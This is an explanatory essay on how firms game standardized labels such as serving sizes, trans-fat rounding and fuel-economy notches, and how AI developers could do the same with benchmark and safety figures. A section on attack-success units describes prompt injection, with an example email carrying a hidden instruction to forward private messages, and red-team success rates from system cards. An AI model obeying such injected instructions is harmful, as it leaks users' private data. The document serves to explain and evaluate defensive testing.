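# How firms game the figures on standardized labels, and how AI developers could do the same

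## What a standardized label does and what counts as gaming it

A standardized label summarizes a product using the same fields, units and measuring rules for every firm, so that readers can compare one firm's product with another's. Examples include the nutrition panel on packaged food, fuel economy stickers on new cars and fee tables for investment funds. Each entry on a label is a reporting field. It stands in for a target quality, which is what the reader wants to know. Grams of trans fat stand in for the harm a food may do to the heart, and miles per gallon for a driver's future fuel bill.

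Gaming a label means improving the reported figure without improving the target quality to match. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now publish figures about their models too, chiefly scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Customers and governments use those scores to compare models, so an AI developer has much the same reason as a food company to work on the figure itself. It also has more room to do so, because no one has defined the AI figures as strictly as food regulators have defined those on the nutrition panel.

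### Why buyers need a common field

Labels exist because sellers know more than buyers. A restaurant owner has seen the hygiene inspection, and a carmaker knows the car's mileage. In theory, sellers might reveal this information without a compulsory label. Suppose equal numbers of restaurants hold each grade from 1 to 5, and each may post its true grade or stay silent. Diners cannot tell the silent ones apart, so they treat them all as average. The 5s therefore gain by posting. Once they do, the average grade among the silent restaurants falls to 2.5, and the 4s gain by posting too. This continues until only the 1s are silent and diners assume that any silent restaurant is a 1. Economists call this unraveling.

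Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the idea in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a number and could show it to another player, the receiver, or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Over 45 rounds, with roles and partners reshuffled at random, senders withheld the number more often than the theory predicts, and receivers guessed too high when it was withheld. Many guessed far above the true average of the withheld numbers. Telling receivers the average of the disclosed numbers made no difference. Telling them what share of senders had disclosed at each number helped, but shoppers rarely have that information.

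This game used abstract numbers, so we cannot infer from it how large the mistake is in a supermarket. But people still made the mistake when the game removed the usual reasons for not disclosing, such as the cost of collecting and publishing the data. That is a fair argument for making a field compulsory. The common unit and the common measuring rule solve a different problem. Without them, a buyer who has true figures for two products still cannot tell which is better.

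The experiment disclosed quality itself, but a real label reports a measurement of it, which a firm can influence without changing the quality.

### Three responses to a label

Suppose a food company's product contains 0.6 grams of trans fat per serving. The company can remove the fat, which improves both the product and the figure on its label. It can cut the fat to 0.4 grams, which US rules let it print as 0, so the figure improves much more than the food does. Or it can leave the recipe unchanged and falsely print 0.

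Only the company that reduces its product to 0.4 grams is gaming the label. The one that prints 0 for a product with 0.6 grams is misreporting, which means entering a figure that is false under the label's own rules. An inspector with a laboratory can catch a false figure but will find nothing wrong with a gamed one.

Whether a practice is gaming or misreporting doesn't depend on whether it is legal. A firm might break the law by building a product that behaves differently under test, but the reading would still be correct, so that counts as gaming here. Gaming is even harder to separate from honest improvement, since the company that went from 0.6 to 0.4 grams did take out some fat. It counts as gaming because a small change in the food produced a large change on the panel.

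### A minimal model

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, describe a seller who can raise a measure either by changing the true attribute or by gaming, and who pays for both. Their application is car fuel economy. A stripped-down version needs one equation:

*reported figure = target quality + gaming effort*, or *F = q + g*, with everything in points on the label.

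In an invented example, each point on the figure brings the firm $12 million in sales. Improving the product by *q* points costs *q*² million dollars, and gaming by *g* points costs 2*g*² million, so each further point costs more than the last. The firm does more of each until a little more would cost as much as it earns. For real improvement, that is where 2*q* = 12, so *q* = 6, and for gaming it is where 4*g* = 12, so *g* = 3. The label shows 9 points, 3 of which come from gaming.

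| Situation | True gain (*q*) | Gaming (*g*) | Reported figure (*F*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Gaming costs a quarter as much | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Buyers pay $6 million per point instead of $12 million | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Buyers spot half of the gamed points and ignore them | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Cheap gaming doubles the reported figure without changing the product. Making the label matter less to buyers reduces gaming, but it also reduces the firm's real work on the product, and gaming still accounts for a third of the reported figure.

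Whether readers can discount for gaming depends on what they know. If they can spot gaming in the particular product, as in the last row, gaming is less profitable and the firm does less of it. If they cannot spot it but know that every firm games by 3 points, they subtract 3 from every label and correctly read 9 as 6. Every firm still spends $18 million on gaming, although none gains by it. If one firm stopped, its label would show 6, readers would take that for 3, and the firm would lose $36 million in sales to save $18 million in gaming costs.

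Readers can badly misjudge products when gaming costs differ between firms in ways readers can't see. The firm from the starting case and the firm that can game cheaply have equally good products, at 6 points each, but their labels show 9 and 18. A careful reader who subtracts the average amount of gaming, 7.5 points, will rate them at 1.5 and 10.5. Even if the first firm improved its product by another 2 points, its label would show 11 and it would still look far worse than its rival.

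Gaming does not always hurt buyers. In Reynaert and Sallee's model, undetected gaming without regulation does hurt them, because they buy the wrong amount of the product and pay more for its apparent quality. But when a regulation requires a certain figure, gaming also makes it cheaper for firms to comply, and some of that saving can reach buyers as lower prices. Suppose the regulator requires 9 points. A firm that complies honestly spends $81 million. A firm that uses the cheapest mix of real improvement and gaming spends $54 million and improves the product by 6 points. If gaming costs a quarter as much, the firm spends $27 million and improves the product by only 3 points. When Reynaert and Sallee simulated the European car market, the benefit to buyers from lower prices outweighed the harm from bad information across a wide range of assumptions. However, their measure of buyers' welfare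 leaves out pollution, which was the reason for the regulation. They also found that regulation roughly tripled what a single firm gains by gaming when all the others are honest.

### Goodhart's law and the work nobody measures

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, made the original remark in 1975 about statistics on the money supply, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the familiar wording. Taken literally, the law is too strong. In the model above, a figure that every firm games by 3 points is still a good measure once readers subtract 3. The figure stops being a good measure when firms game it by different amounts that readers cannot see.

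In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a separate problem that arises even without deception. An employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which rewards drilling for the test at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking. They concluded that where important work isn't measured, a weak bonus or even a flat wage can be better than a strong bonus.

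The same thing can happen with a label. A hypothetical firm has ten engineers and a product with two qualities that buyers value equally. Each quality's score is the square root of the number of engineers working on it. With five engineers on each, the product scores about 2.24 on each quality, or 4.47 in total. When a label is introduced that covers only one quality, the firm puts eight engineers on that quality and leaves two on the other. The labeled quality rises to 2.83, the other falls to 1.41, and the total drops to 4.24. Every figure on the label is correct and the labeled quality has improved, but the product is worse for buyers.

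Whether that counts as gaming depends on how broadly we define the target quality. If readers only wanted to know about the labeled quality, the firm has improved the product honestly, but if they took the label as a guide to the whole product, the figure rose while the product's overall quality fell. The question is more pressing for AI models than for margarine, because people tend to read a score on a set of programming problems as a sign of how good the model is at programming, or even how good it is overall.

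### What AI developers report, and who picks the test

US food manufacturers decide very little about their nutrition panels. Regulators prescribe which nutrients to list, their order, the units, the rounding and the reference amounts used to set serving sizes, and they name the laboratory methods for checking the figures. AI reporting in late 2026 is far less standardized.

The model card is the oldest of the AI formats. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, as a short document to go with a trained model, with headings such as intended use, metrics, evaluation data and caveats. The headings are suggestions, and the developer picks the metrics. System cards came later and are usually much longer. They describe a model along with the safeguards and tools around it, and they have no common template either. Most readers want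 the test results from both kinds of card, and the developer chooses which tests to run and how to run them.

This makes even a true score hard to interpret. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers 101,955 published results on 5,816 models. It traces one of these, a score of 0.994 for OpenAI's GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, to accuracy on one part of a 500-problem version of the benchmark, in a collection kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them. Some of the gap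 may come from how the results were collected, since automatic converters and leaderboard scraping could have missed a setting buried in a long PDF. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, so a reader usually has no figure from another party to check against.

The European Union has a form that is much more like a label. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a Model Documentation Form with preset boxes. Several boxes require a specific unit or level of precision. The developer enters the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to at least two significant figures, the training computation in floating point operations, and the training energy in megawatt-hours.

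The form lacks a measuring rule. Until the Commission adopts one, each developer describes its own method for measuring or estimating energy and computation. For the computation needed to run the finished model, the developer also chooses the task and the hardware. The form's example is generating 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. The form has no box for the results of capability or safety tests. A separate chapter of the code covers the extra documentation for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The public sees the form only if the developer publishes it. Regulators can ask for the parts they need, and companies that build products on the model receive selected parts.

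California took nearly the opposite course, requiring a public document with hardly any numbers. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. With each new model, the developer must publish a transparency report that lists the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of these fixed fields shows how well or how safely the model performs.

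Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But they carry out these assessments under a framework they write themselves, with thresholds they define. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the act prescribes no test, and a developer can comply by putting the required information in its own system card or model card. The act does address misreporting, by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

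The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has no public reporting field. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company agrees to run internal controls on its most advanced models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an external auditor, and have a board committee receive the reports. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended" by the company itself, according to the text quoted in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026). The accord names areas to watch, including cybersecurity and chemical threats, but lets each company decide what to measure in them and how.

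That may change a little. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The minimum standards are due by January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik, 2026). If those standards name particular tests and how to run them, the six companies will have the start of a common rule for measurement. If they only list the kinds of control a company should have, each company will keep choosing its own tests.

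## Changing the unit: serving sizes, and rates per attempt or per user in AI

A standard that specifies a test also has to specify the unit for reporting the result. Otherwise, a firm can report a better figure that is still correct by choosing a different unit. A cookie manufacturer would rather state calories per cookie than per two cookies, and an AI developer can state how often attacks succeed per attempt or per target.

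### How a US food gets its serving size

US law defines a serving as the amount people customarily eat on one occasion, which may differ from the amount they should eat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets this "reference amount" for each category of food, based partly on a national survey of what people eat. A note to *21 CFR 101.12 Table 2* (2026) in the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to convert the reference amount into the household measure that best suits their product, such as cups, slices or pieces.

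According to the FDA's *Food Labeling* (2019), a guide for manufacturers, a package sold individually counts as one serving if it holds less than twice the reference amount. For soda the reference amount is 12 fluid ounces, so a 20-ounce bottle holds 167% of it and the label must give figures for the whole bottle. If the reference amount were 8 ounces, the same bottle would hold 250% of it, and the manufacturer could lead with the figures for 8 ounces.

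For pieces inside a larger pack, the serving depends on the weight of each piece. Suppose a cookie has 5 calories per gram and the reference amount is 30 grams:

| Weight of one cookie | Share of reference amount | Serving on the label | Calories per serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 g | 50% | two cookies | 150 |
| 18 g | 60% | one or two, as the manufacturer prefers | 90 or 180 |
| 21 g | 70% | one cookie | 105 |
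| 45 g | 150% | one cookie | 225 |

The manufacturer of the 18-gram cookie can halve its calorie figure without changing the recipe. The manufacturer of the 15-gram cookie does not have that option, but it can make the cookie bigger. At 21 grams, the cookie is 40% heavier, but the calories per serving fall from 150 to 105 because the serving drops from two cookies to one. The FDA has blocked some other methods. For instance, a low-calorie frosting must use the same two-tablespoon reference amount as ordinary frosting, so its manufacturer cannot lower the calorie figure by using a smaller serving.

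*Trying to eat healthy?*, a CU Boulder news item on research by the marketing professor Donald Lichtenstein, describes a 2-ounce, 200-calorie candy bar. The label shows 200 calories per serving if the manufacturer calls the bar one serving, but 100 if it calls it two, and the listed fat and sugar halve as well. A buyer who eats the whole bar gets 200 calories either way.

Under the current rules, a manufacturer often can't do this with a bar that shops sell singly. A 2-ounce bar is 56 grams by the FDA's conversion, or 187% of the 30-gram reference amount, so it has to be one serving. In a bag of many bars, though, the manufacturer can still get down to 100 calories by molding the same chocolate into 1-ounce bars, each of which counts as a serving. This changes more than the label, since some people will stop after one small bar.

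The American Marketing Association's *Why It's So Easy to Binge on Unhealthy Snacks* (2019) says manufacturers post the lowest serving size the rules allow, but this is marketing researchers' description of the industry, not a measurement of how often it happens. The evidence on how buyers respond is better.

### What a smaller serving does to buyers

Mohr, Lichtenstein and Janiszewski (2012), in *The Effect of Marketer-Suggested Serving Size on Consumer Responses*, ran three studies that changed the stated serving size, and with it the calories per serving, but not the amount of food. When the stated serving was smaller, people expected to feel less guilty about eating the food and were more willing to buy it. The serving size also affected what they chose.

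Shrinking the serving size affected careful label readers most. People who paid more attention to nutrition looked harder at the calories but no harder at the serving size, so a low calorie figure influenced them more. People with little concern about their diet hardly changed their feelings of guilt or their purchasing decisions, according to Medical Xpress' *Food nutrition labels influencing health-conscious consumers to choose more calories* (2012). Health-conscious shoppers did adjust for the serving size once the researchers warned them that manufacturers can manipulate it, so they were evidently able to do the sum but had not realized they needed to.

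In *Seduced by the Label* (2016), Ossama Elshiewy, Steffen Jahn and Yasemin Boztug studied two years of purchases of 61 yogurt and cookie products in European supermarkets, from before and after a voluntary nutrition label was introduced on the front of the pack. Manufacturers set the recommended serving sizes for this label themselves. After it appeared, sales rose for yogurts with smaller recommended servings, but not for cookies with smaller recommended servings.

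The researchers had predicted the difference. It also fits what Mohr and colleagues found about attention, if yogurt buyers are more likely than cookie buyers to be watching their calories, but purchase records can't show what a shopper was thinking. The cookie result gives some reason to doubt that chocolate bars might show the same effect as yogurt, a worry raised in FoodNavigator's *Consumers buy more when recommended serving sizes are smaller*.

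This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment. Comparing sales before and after the label accounts for lasting differences between products, such as a famous brand, but not for other changes that happened at the same time, such as a new advertising campaign for the yogurts with small servings.

The same study comes closest to showing that firms choose serving sizes that make their products look healthier. Within a category, the least healthy versions tended to have smaller recommended servings. People may eat some rich products in smaller amounts, but that would be a poor excuse for a firm that sold rich and plain yogurt in identical cups and printed a smaller serving only on the rich one.

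A fixed unit stops manufacturers from choosing their own. FoodNavigator's *Food labelling dismissed as ‘marketing tool’ to skew nutritional data* (2016) describes the UK's traffic-light label, which gives amounts per 100 grams and colors them green, amber or red by common thresholds. On this label, the chocolate bar has 357 calories per 100 grams, however many servings the manufacturer divides it into. But people rarely eat exactly 100 grams of a food, so although shoppers can tell which of two bars has more calories for its weight, they need the bar's weight to calculate the calories in the whole bar.

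### The 2016 revision and its side effect

The FDA kept the serving as its unit and tried to make it more realistic. Its new rule, also titled *Food Labeling* (2016), updated the reference amounts to match newer data on what people eat, changed the definition of a single-serving container and required a second column of figures on some packages. The stated serving grew for many products.

The second column is generally required on packages that hold between two and three times the reference amount, which one person might well eat in one sitting. A 75-gram bag of the cookies above would show 150 calories for a 30-gram serving and 375 for the whole bag, so readers wouldn't have to do the multiplication that Mohr and colleagues' participants failed to do. The requirement doesn't apply above three times the reference amount, so a 95-gram bag could have a single column. A smaller serving also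 makes it easier for a food to fall below the limit for printing 0 grams of trans fat.

Larger servings on a label can cause a different problem by leading people to serve and buy more food. Steven Dallas, Peggy Liu and Peter Ubel studied this in *Potential problems with increasing serving sizes on the Nutrition Facts label* (2015), while the revision was still a proposal. They first asked 101 people what a serving size means, and over 78% wrongly took it for the amount a person can or should eat in one sitting as part of a healthy diet. In three further studies, they showed people either the existing label or the proposed one with larger servings. Those who saw the proposed label served themselves 41% more cookies, gave another person 27% more cheese crackers, and bought 43% more lasagna for others, which they cut into slices 22% larger.

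These three studies had between 51 and 61 participants each, so the percentages are rough, although they all point in the same direction. The studies don't show what shoppers did once the new labels reached the shelves, but they make it harder to say which serving size is honest. A small serving size makes a food look light, which can increase sales, while many people read a large one as permission to eat more. A manufacturer that picks the smaller size might therefore sell more packages and lead people to serve themselves less at a time.

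### One attack or a hundred

AI developers choose a unit when they report how well a model resists attack. In one kind of attack, prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something the model will read during a task, hoping the model will obey it. For example, if a model is summarizing an inbox, one of the emails might contain a hidden instruction to forward private messages to a stranger.

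Suppose 1% of such attempts succeed. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.99, and if the attempts are independent, 100 in a row all fail with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remaining 63%. In general, for a success rate *p* per attempt and *k* attempts, it is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*.

Ten attempts give 9.6% and 200 give 87%. A developer that reports 1% and another that reports 63% may be describing equally secure models.

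Independence is a strong assumption. At the opposite extreme, every attack might succeed on 1% of tasks and none on the other 99%. An attacker who tries 100 times on one task would then still have a 1% chance of success. Most models will fall between these extremes, so a reader who has only the rate for one attempt can't work out the rate for 100, and the developer has to measure it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports the chance of a successful attack within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. (Anthropic has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The testing firm Gray Swan ran attacks from its public competitions against several models in 37 scenarios. The last column below applies the formula to the rate for a single attempt.

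| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

For Fable 5.1, rounding causes the gap between the last two columns. Five of 7,124 runs succeeded, or 0.07%, and the formula gives 1.0% for that rate. For the other two models, the measured rate does rise more slowly than it would if attempts were independent.

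A developer might want to report the rate from either end of this table. The single-attempt rate makes any model look safer, while the rate at 15 attempts makes progress look bigger. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is half a percentage point at one attempt and 5.5 points at 15, although the ratio between the two models' rates is about six in both cases.

The formula can be badly wrong over longer runs. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one had succeeded reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have passed 78.6% by the eighth.

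The Fable 5.1 card also has a coding test with 40 scenarios, in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, so the same runs give a success rate of 9% per attempt or 78% per scenario. The attacker failed every time in the other nine scenarios, which almost certainly would not have happened if the attempts had been independent and every scenario equally weak. Neither percentage is much evidence about the new model, because Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards divert some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses in this test.

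Changing the unit can reverse a ranking. In a test of computer use with 14 scenarios, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts, once in each of two scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 with extended reasoning on succeeded five times, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 is therefore safer per attempt, but Opus 5 is safer per scenario. Anthropic notes that with so few successes the difference is noise, but a marketing department could still choose the unit that made its model look better.

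The unit a reader needs depends on the attacker. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get 200 tries, since they don't know the details of their target and each attempt raises the risk of detection. That is reasonable for someone trying to break into one company. But the card also describes an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and doesn't care whose data comes back. If the attack has an independent 0.1% chance of working on each inbox, each owner faces a 0.1% risk, but the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success.

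Nothing in this card suggests that Anthropic chose a unit to flatter its models. For the coding and computer tests, it printed the rate per attempt and the count of scenarios in adjacent columns. It also included results from a stronger attacker that got through in 38 of the 40 coding scenarios. A developer that printed only the rate per attempt would deserve more suspicion, particularly if it had counted scenarios for its previous model.

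### Messages, users and people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often people show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives each estimate as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages, but not as a number of people. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, and journalists used that figure to calculate how many people the shares represented. The numbers in the last column of the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

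| Possible sign | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% (broader definition) | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

All three columns can be correct at once, but one message in 10,000 sounds negligible, while half a million people a week sounds like a public health emergency. V2 Radio used the headcount in its headline, *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide*.

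The share of users is higher than the share of messages for much the same reason that at least one of many attacks is more likely to succeed than a single attack. A user counts if even one of their messages shows the sign, however many ordinary messages they send. Suppose 1,000 people send 20 messages each, and one of them sends two that show signs of mania. That is 0.01% of messages and 0.1% of users. The share of users also depends on the length of the period. If the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the share over a year would still be 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%. OpenAI's figures don't show which case is closer to the truth.

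Any error in the rate carries over to the headcount. OpenAI explains that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. If it wrongly flagged 0.02% of users, those errors would account for 160,000 of the 560,000 people. The system also misses cases, which lowers the count. The three headcounts can't be added together, because one person may appear in all of them.

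A headcount tells a health service how many people may need help, but it is a poor way to compare chatbots because it grows with the number of users. A chatbot with 8 million users and ten times ChatGPT's rate of suicidal conversations would have a tenth of ChatGPT's headcount. None of the three units shows whether ChatGPT caused the distress, which some of its users would have felt anyway.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the rates to hide the scale of the problem. Each time, it gave the share of users first, then the much smaller share of messages in the same sentence. The suicide figures are flawed, though, because the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Under the broader definition, the share of users and the 1.2 million figure based on it would probably have been higher.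 The post doesn't explain why the definitions differ, but the difference isn't enough to show that OpenAI meant to mislead readers.

The figure at the top of the post, a 65–80% reduction in responses that fall short of OpenAI's desired behavior, is harder to defend. It is a relative change, and the post doesn't give the rate in ordinary use before or after it. A 65% cut could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI must have estimated both rates to calculate the cut, and leaving them out flatters the company whether or not it meant to. The post does give rates for tests built from deliberately difficult conversations. On the mental health test, the share of responses that fell short dropped from 73% to 8%. But OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use, so they can't replace the missing rates.

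## Rounding to zero and staying just inside a threshold

A firm that has to use a fixed unit can still take advantage of the thresholds in a rule. Rounding rules set a threshold below which a manufacturer prints an amount as 0 rather than 0.5. A tax or a warning label applies only to products past a certain threshold. A firm may therefore gain more from a tiny change that moves a product across a threshold than from a large improvement that doesn't.

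### How 0.4 grams becomes 0

US manufacturers have had to list trans fat on the nutrition panel since January 2006. Trans fat contributes to heart disease by raising LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, and lowering HDL, the protective kind. Small amounts occur naturally in meat and milk, but the main source was partially hydrogenated oils, liquid vegetable oils hardened with hydrogen.

Manufacturers print trans fat as 0 if a serving has less than 0.5 grams, and round amounts from 0.5 to 5 grams to the nearest half gram. Without the exception for small amounts, 0.3 or 0.4 grams would round up to 0.5. A manufacturer at 0.5 grams per serving can get to 0 on the label by removing a fifth of the trans fat or by printing a smaller serving size.

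In an Associated Press story that ran in The Washington Times (2007), FDA official Julie Moss gave two reasons for the half-gram line: trans fat is difficult to measure at low levels, and the rules for saturated fat use the same limit. The first reason justifies some tolerance, since a label shouldn't distinguish between amounts that a laboratory can't tell apart, but it doesn't explain why the tolerance has to be as wide as half a gram. Canada bars zero claims on foods with more than 0.2 grams, according to *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest. The group's own laboratory tests found 0.3 or 0.4 grams in each of five popular spreads sold as having 0 grams. All five complied with US rules, though Canada would have barred their zero claims.

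Someone who eats five servings a day of spreads, crackers and cookies, each with 0.4 grams of trans fat, gets 2 grams while every panel shows 0. The American Heart Association recommended less than 2 grams a day at the time. According to CSPI, the average person already got about 2 grams a day from milk and meat, so the five servings would roughly double their intake.

The food industry replied that 0.4 grams is not typical. Robert Earl of the Grocery Manufacturers Association told the Associated Press that products labeled as zero probably contained far less than half a gram, for example from a little oil used to help seasoning stick. The five spreads are a counterexample, but a campaign group picked them, so they don't show what is typical. The same dispute arose when the FDA estimated how much trans fat Americans ate. It assumed 0.4 grams in every food labeled as zero, while critics put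 the usual amount at 0.2 grams or less. By the critics' figure, the five servings contain at most 1 gram.

### Two counts that seem to disagree

Clapp, Curtis and colleagues checked the ingredient lists of 4,340 top-selling foods for *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (2014). They found partially hydrogenated oil in 391 (9%), and the labels on 330 of those foods (84%) listed 0 grams of trans fat.

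An industry count is much less alarming. Food Essentials, a company that collects label data, found partially hydrogenated oil in 4,610 of 74,249 products claiming zero trans fat, or 6.2%, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *How many products making ‘0g trans-fat’ claims still contain partially hydrogenated vegetable oil (PHOs)?* Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter reported the same count under the headline *For Most Products, 0 g Trans Fat Really Means Zero*.

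The 84% is the share of foods with the oil that declare zero. The 6.2% is the share of foods declaring zero that have the oil. We can estimate the second share from Clapp and colleagues' data as well, if we assume that every food without the oil declared 0 grams:

| | Contains the oil | Doesn't contain it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares 0 g | 330 | 3,949 | 4,279 |
| Declares 0.5 g or more | 61 | 0 | 61 |
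| Total | 391 | 3,949 | 4,340 |

On this assumption, 330 of the 4,279 foods declaring zero, or 7.7%, contained the oil. The true share would be slightly higher, because some meat and dairy products probably declared natural trans fat, so the two counts agree fairly well. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a shopper holding a package marked 0 grams, who would have been right to trust most such packages. The larger figure is more useful for judging the rounding rule, because it shows that most foods containing the oil declared zero.

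Neither count shows that manufacturers deliberately stayed just under half a gram. Clapp and colleagues worked from labels and ingredient lists, so the 330 foods could have held anything from a trace to almost half a gram. If manufacturers had been aiming to stay just under, laboratory tests on a large sample would find many foods at 0.3 or 0.4 grams and unusually few at 0.5 or 0.6. Five spreads are too few to show such a pattern.

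### What the trans fat label achieved

The label did a lot of good despite the rounding. The Associated Press reported in 2007 that the requirement had led many companies to switch to other fats. By 2012, about nine in ten of the foods that Clapp and colleagues checked didn't contain the oil. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that trans fat levels in blood samples from white American adults were 58% lower in 2009 than in 2000. The label wasn't the only cause of that drop, since New York and Philadelphia were also forcing restaurants to stop using trans fat, and the publicity about heart disease probably changed what people bought.

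The half-gram threshold helps explain why labeling reduced trans fat but didn't eliminate it. A manufacturer that cut the trans fat in a cookie from 2 grams to 0.4 removed 80% of it and got a 0 on the panel. Removing the rest would have cost more money without changing the panel. Clapp and colleagues found comparable products without partially hydrogenated oil in every food category they assessed, so removing it was feasible, but they concluded that labeling alone had not eliminated it. In 2015 the FDA decided that these oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", and most uses had to end by June 2018.

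### Bunching in cars, cereals and late flights

To check whether firms are aiming for a threshold, economists count the products just above and just below it. The two counts should be similar if firms ignore the threshold. Bunching is an excess of products on the favorable side, often with a gap on the other.

In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod studied how carmakers respond to fuel economy rules, including the US gas guzzler tax, which rises in steps. A carmaker pays nothing on a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 on one rated at 22.4, with further steps up to $7,700 for cars below 12.5. Sallee and Slemrod found more cars than expected just on the favorable side of the steps, which suggests that carmakers adjusted their ratings precisely. For someone who drives 12,000 miles a year, the difference between 22.4 and 22.5 miles per gallon is about 2.4 gallons of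 fuel a year. Window stickers create similar thresholds by rounding to a whole number, so 22.4 appears as 22 and 22.5 as 23.

Chile's food warnings led to bunching along with much larger changes in the products. Since 2016, manufacturers have had to print a black warning on foods that exceed certain limits per 100 grams, including limits on sugar and calories. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (2023), Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero combined data on supermarket purchases with data on what the foods contained before and after the law. Demand for breakfast cereals with a warning fell by about a quarter relative to cereals without one. Manufacturers changed many recipes, and products bunched just below the limits. The researchers estimated that the warnings gave buyers a benefit worth 1.6% of food spending, and that manufacturers' responses increased this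 benefit.

Products bunched just inside a limit look the same whether firms changed them a lot or a little. The first limit for sugar in solid food was 22.5 grams per 100 grams. A cereal that went from 35 grams to 22 lost more than a third of its sugar, while one that went from 23 to 22 lost 4%. To tell them apart, we need to know where each product started, which is why Barahona and his co-authors' data from before the law are useful. We also need to know whether the target quality improved along with the figure. A cereal that lost a third of its sugar to reach 22 grams is bunching, but it isn't gaming the limit in a way that should worry a buyer.

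The US Department of Transportation has collected flight records from large airlines since 1987, and it ranks the airlines by their share of flights that reach the gate less than 15 minutes late. An airline can therefore climb the ranking by cutting a delay from 15 minutes to 14, but not by cutting one from 60 minutes to 30. The American Economic Association's *How do firms respond to quality disclosure requirements?* (2015) summarizes research by Silke Forbes, Mara Lederman and Trevor Tombe, who searched millions of flight records for signs that airlines were cutting delays to just under 15 minutes.

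To find out which flights an airline had hurried, researchers estimated each plane's arrival at the gate by adding its usual taxi time to its touchdown time. A simple count of flights that arrived 14 minutes late wouldn't have shown this. A plane that landed nine minutes late and usually took six minutes to taxi had an expected delay of 15 minutes. Planes with exactly that expected delay were significantly more likely than the average flight to reach the gate one minute earlier than expected. They taxied faster than other planes, presumably because the airlines found them a gate or a ground crew sooner. Their passengers gained about a minute, but other passengers may have waited longer if a crew left their plane to meet one that was about to count as late.

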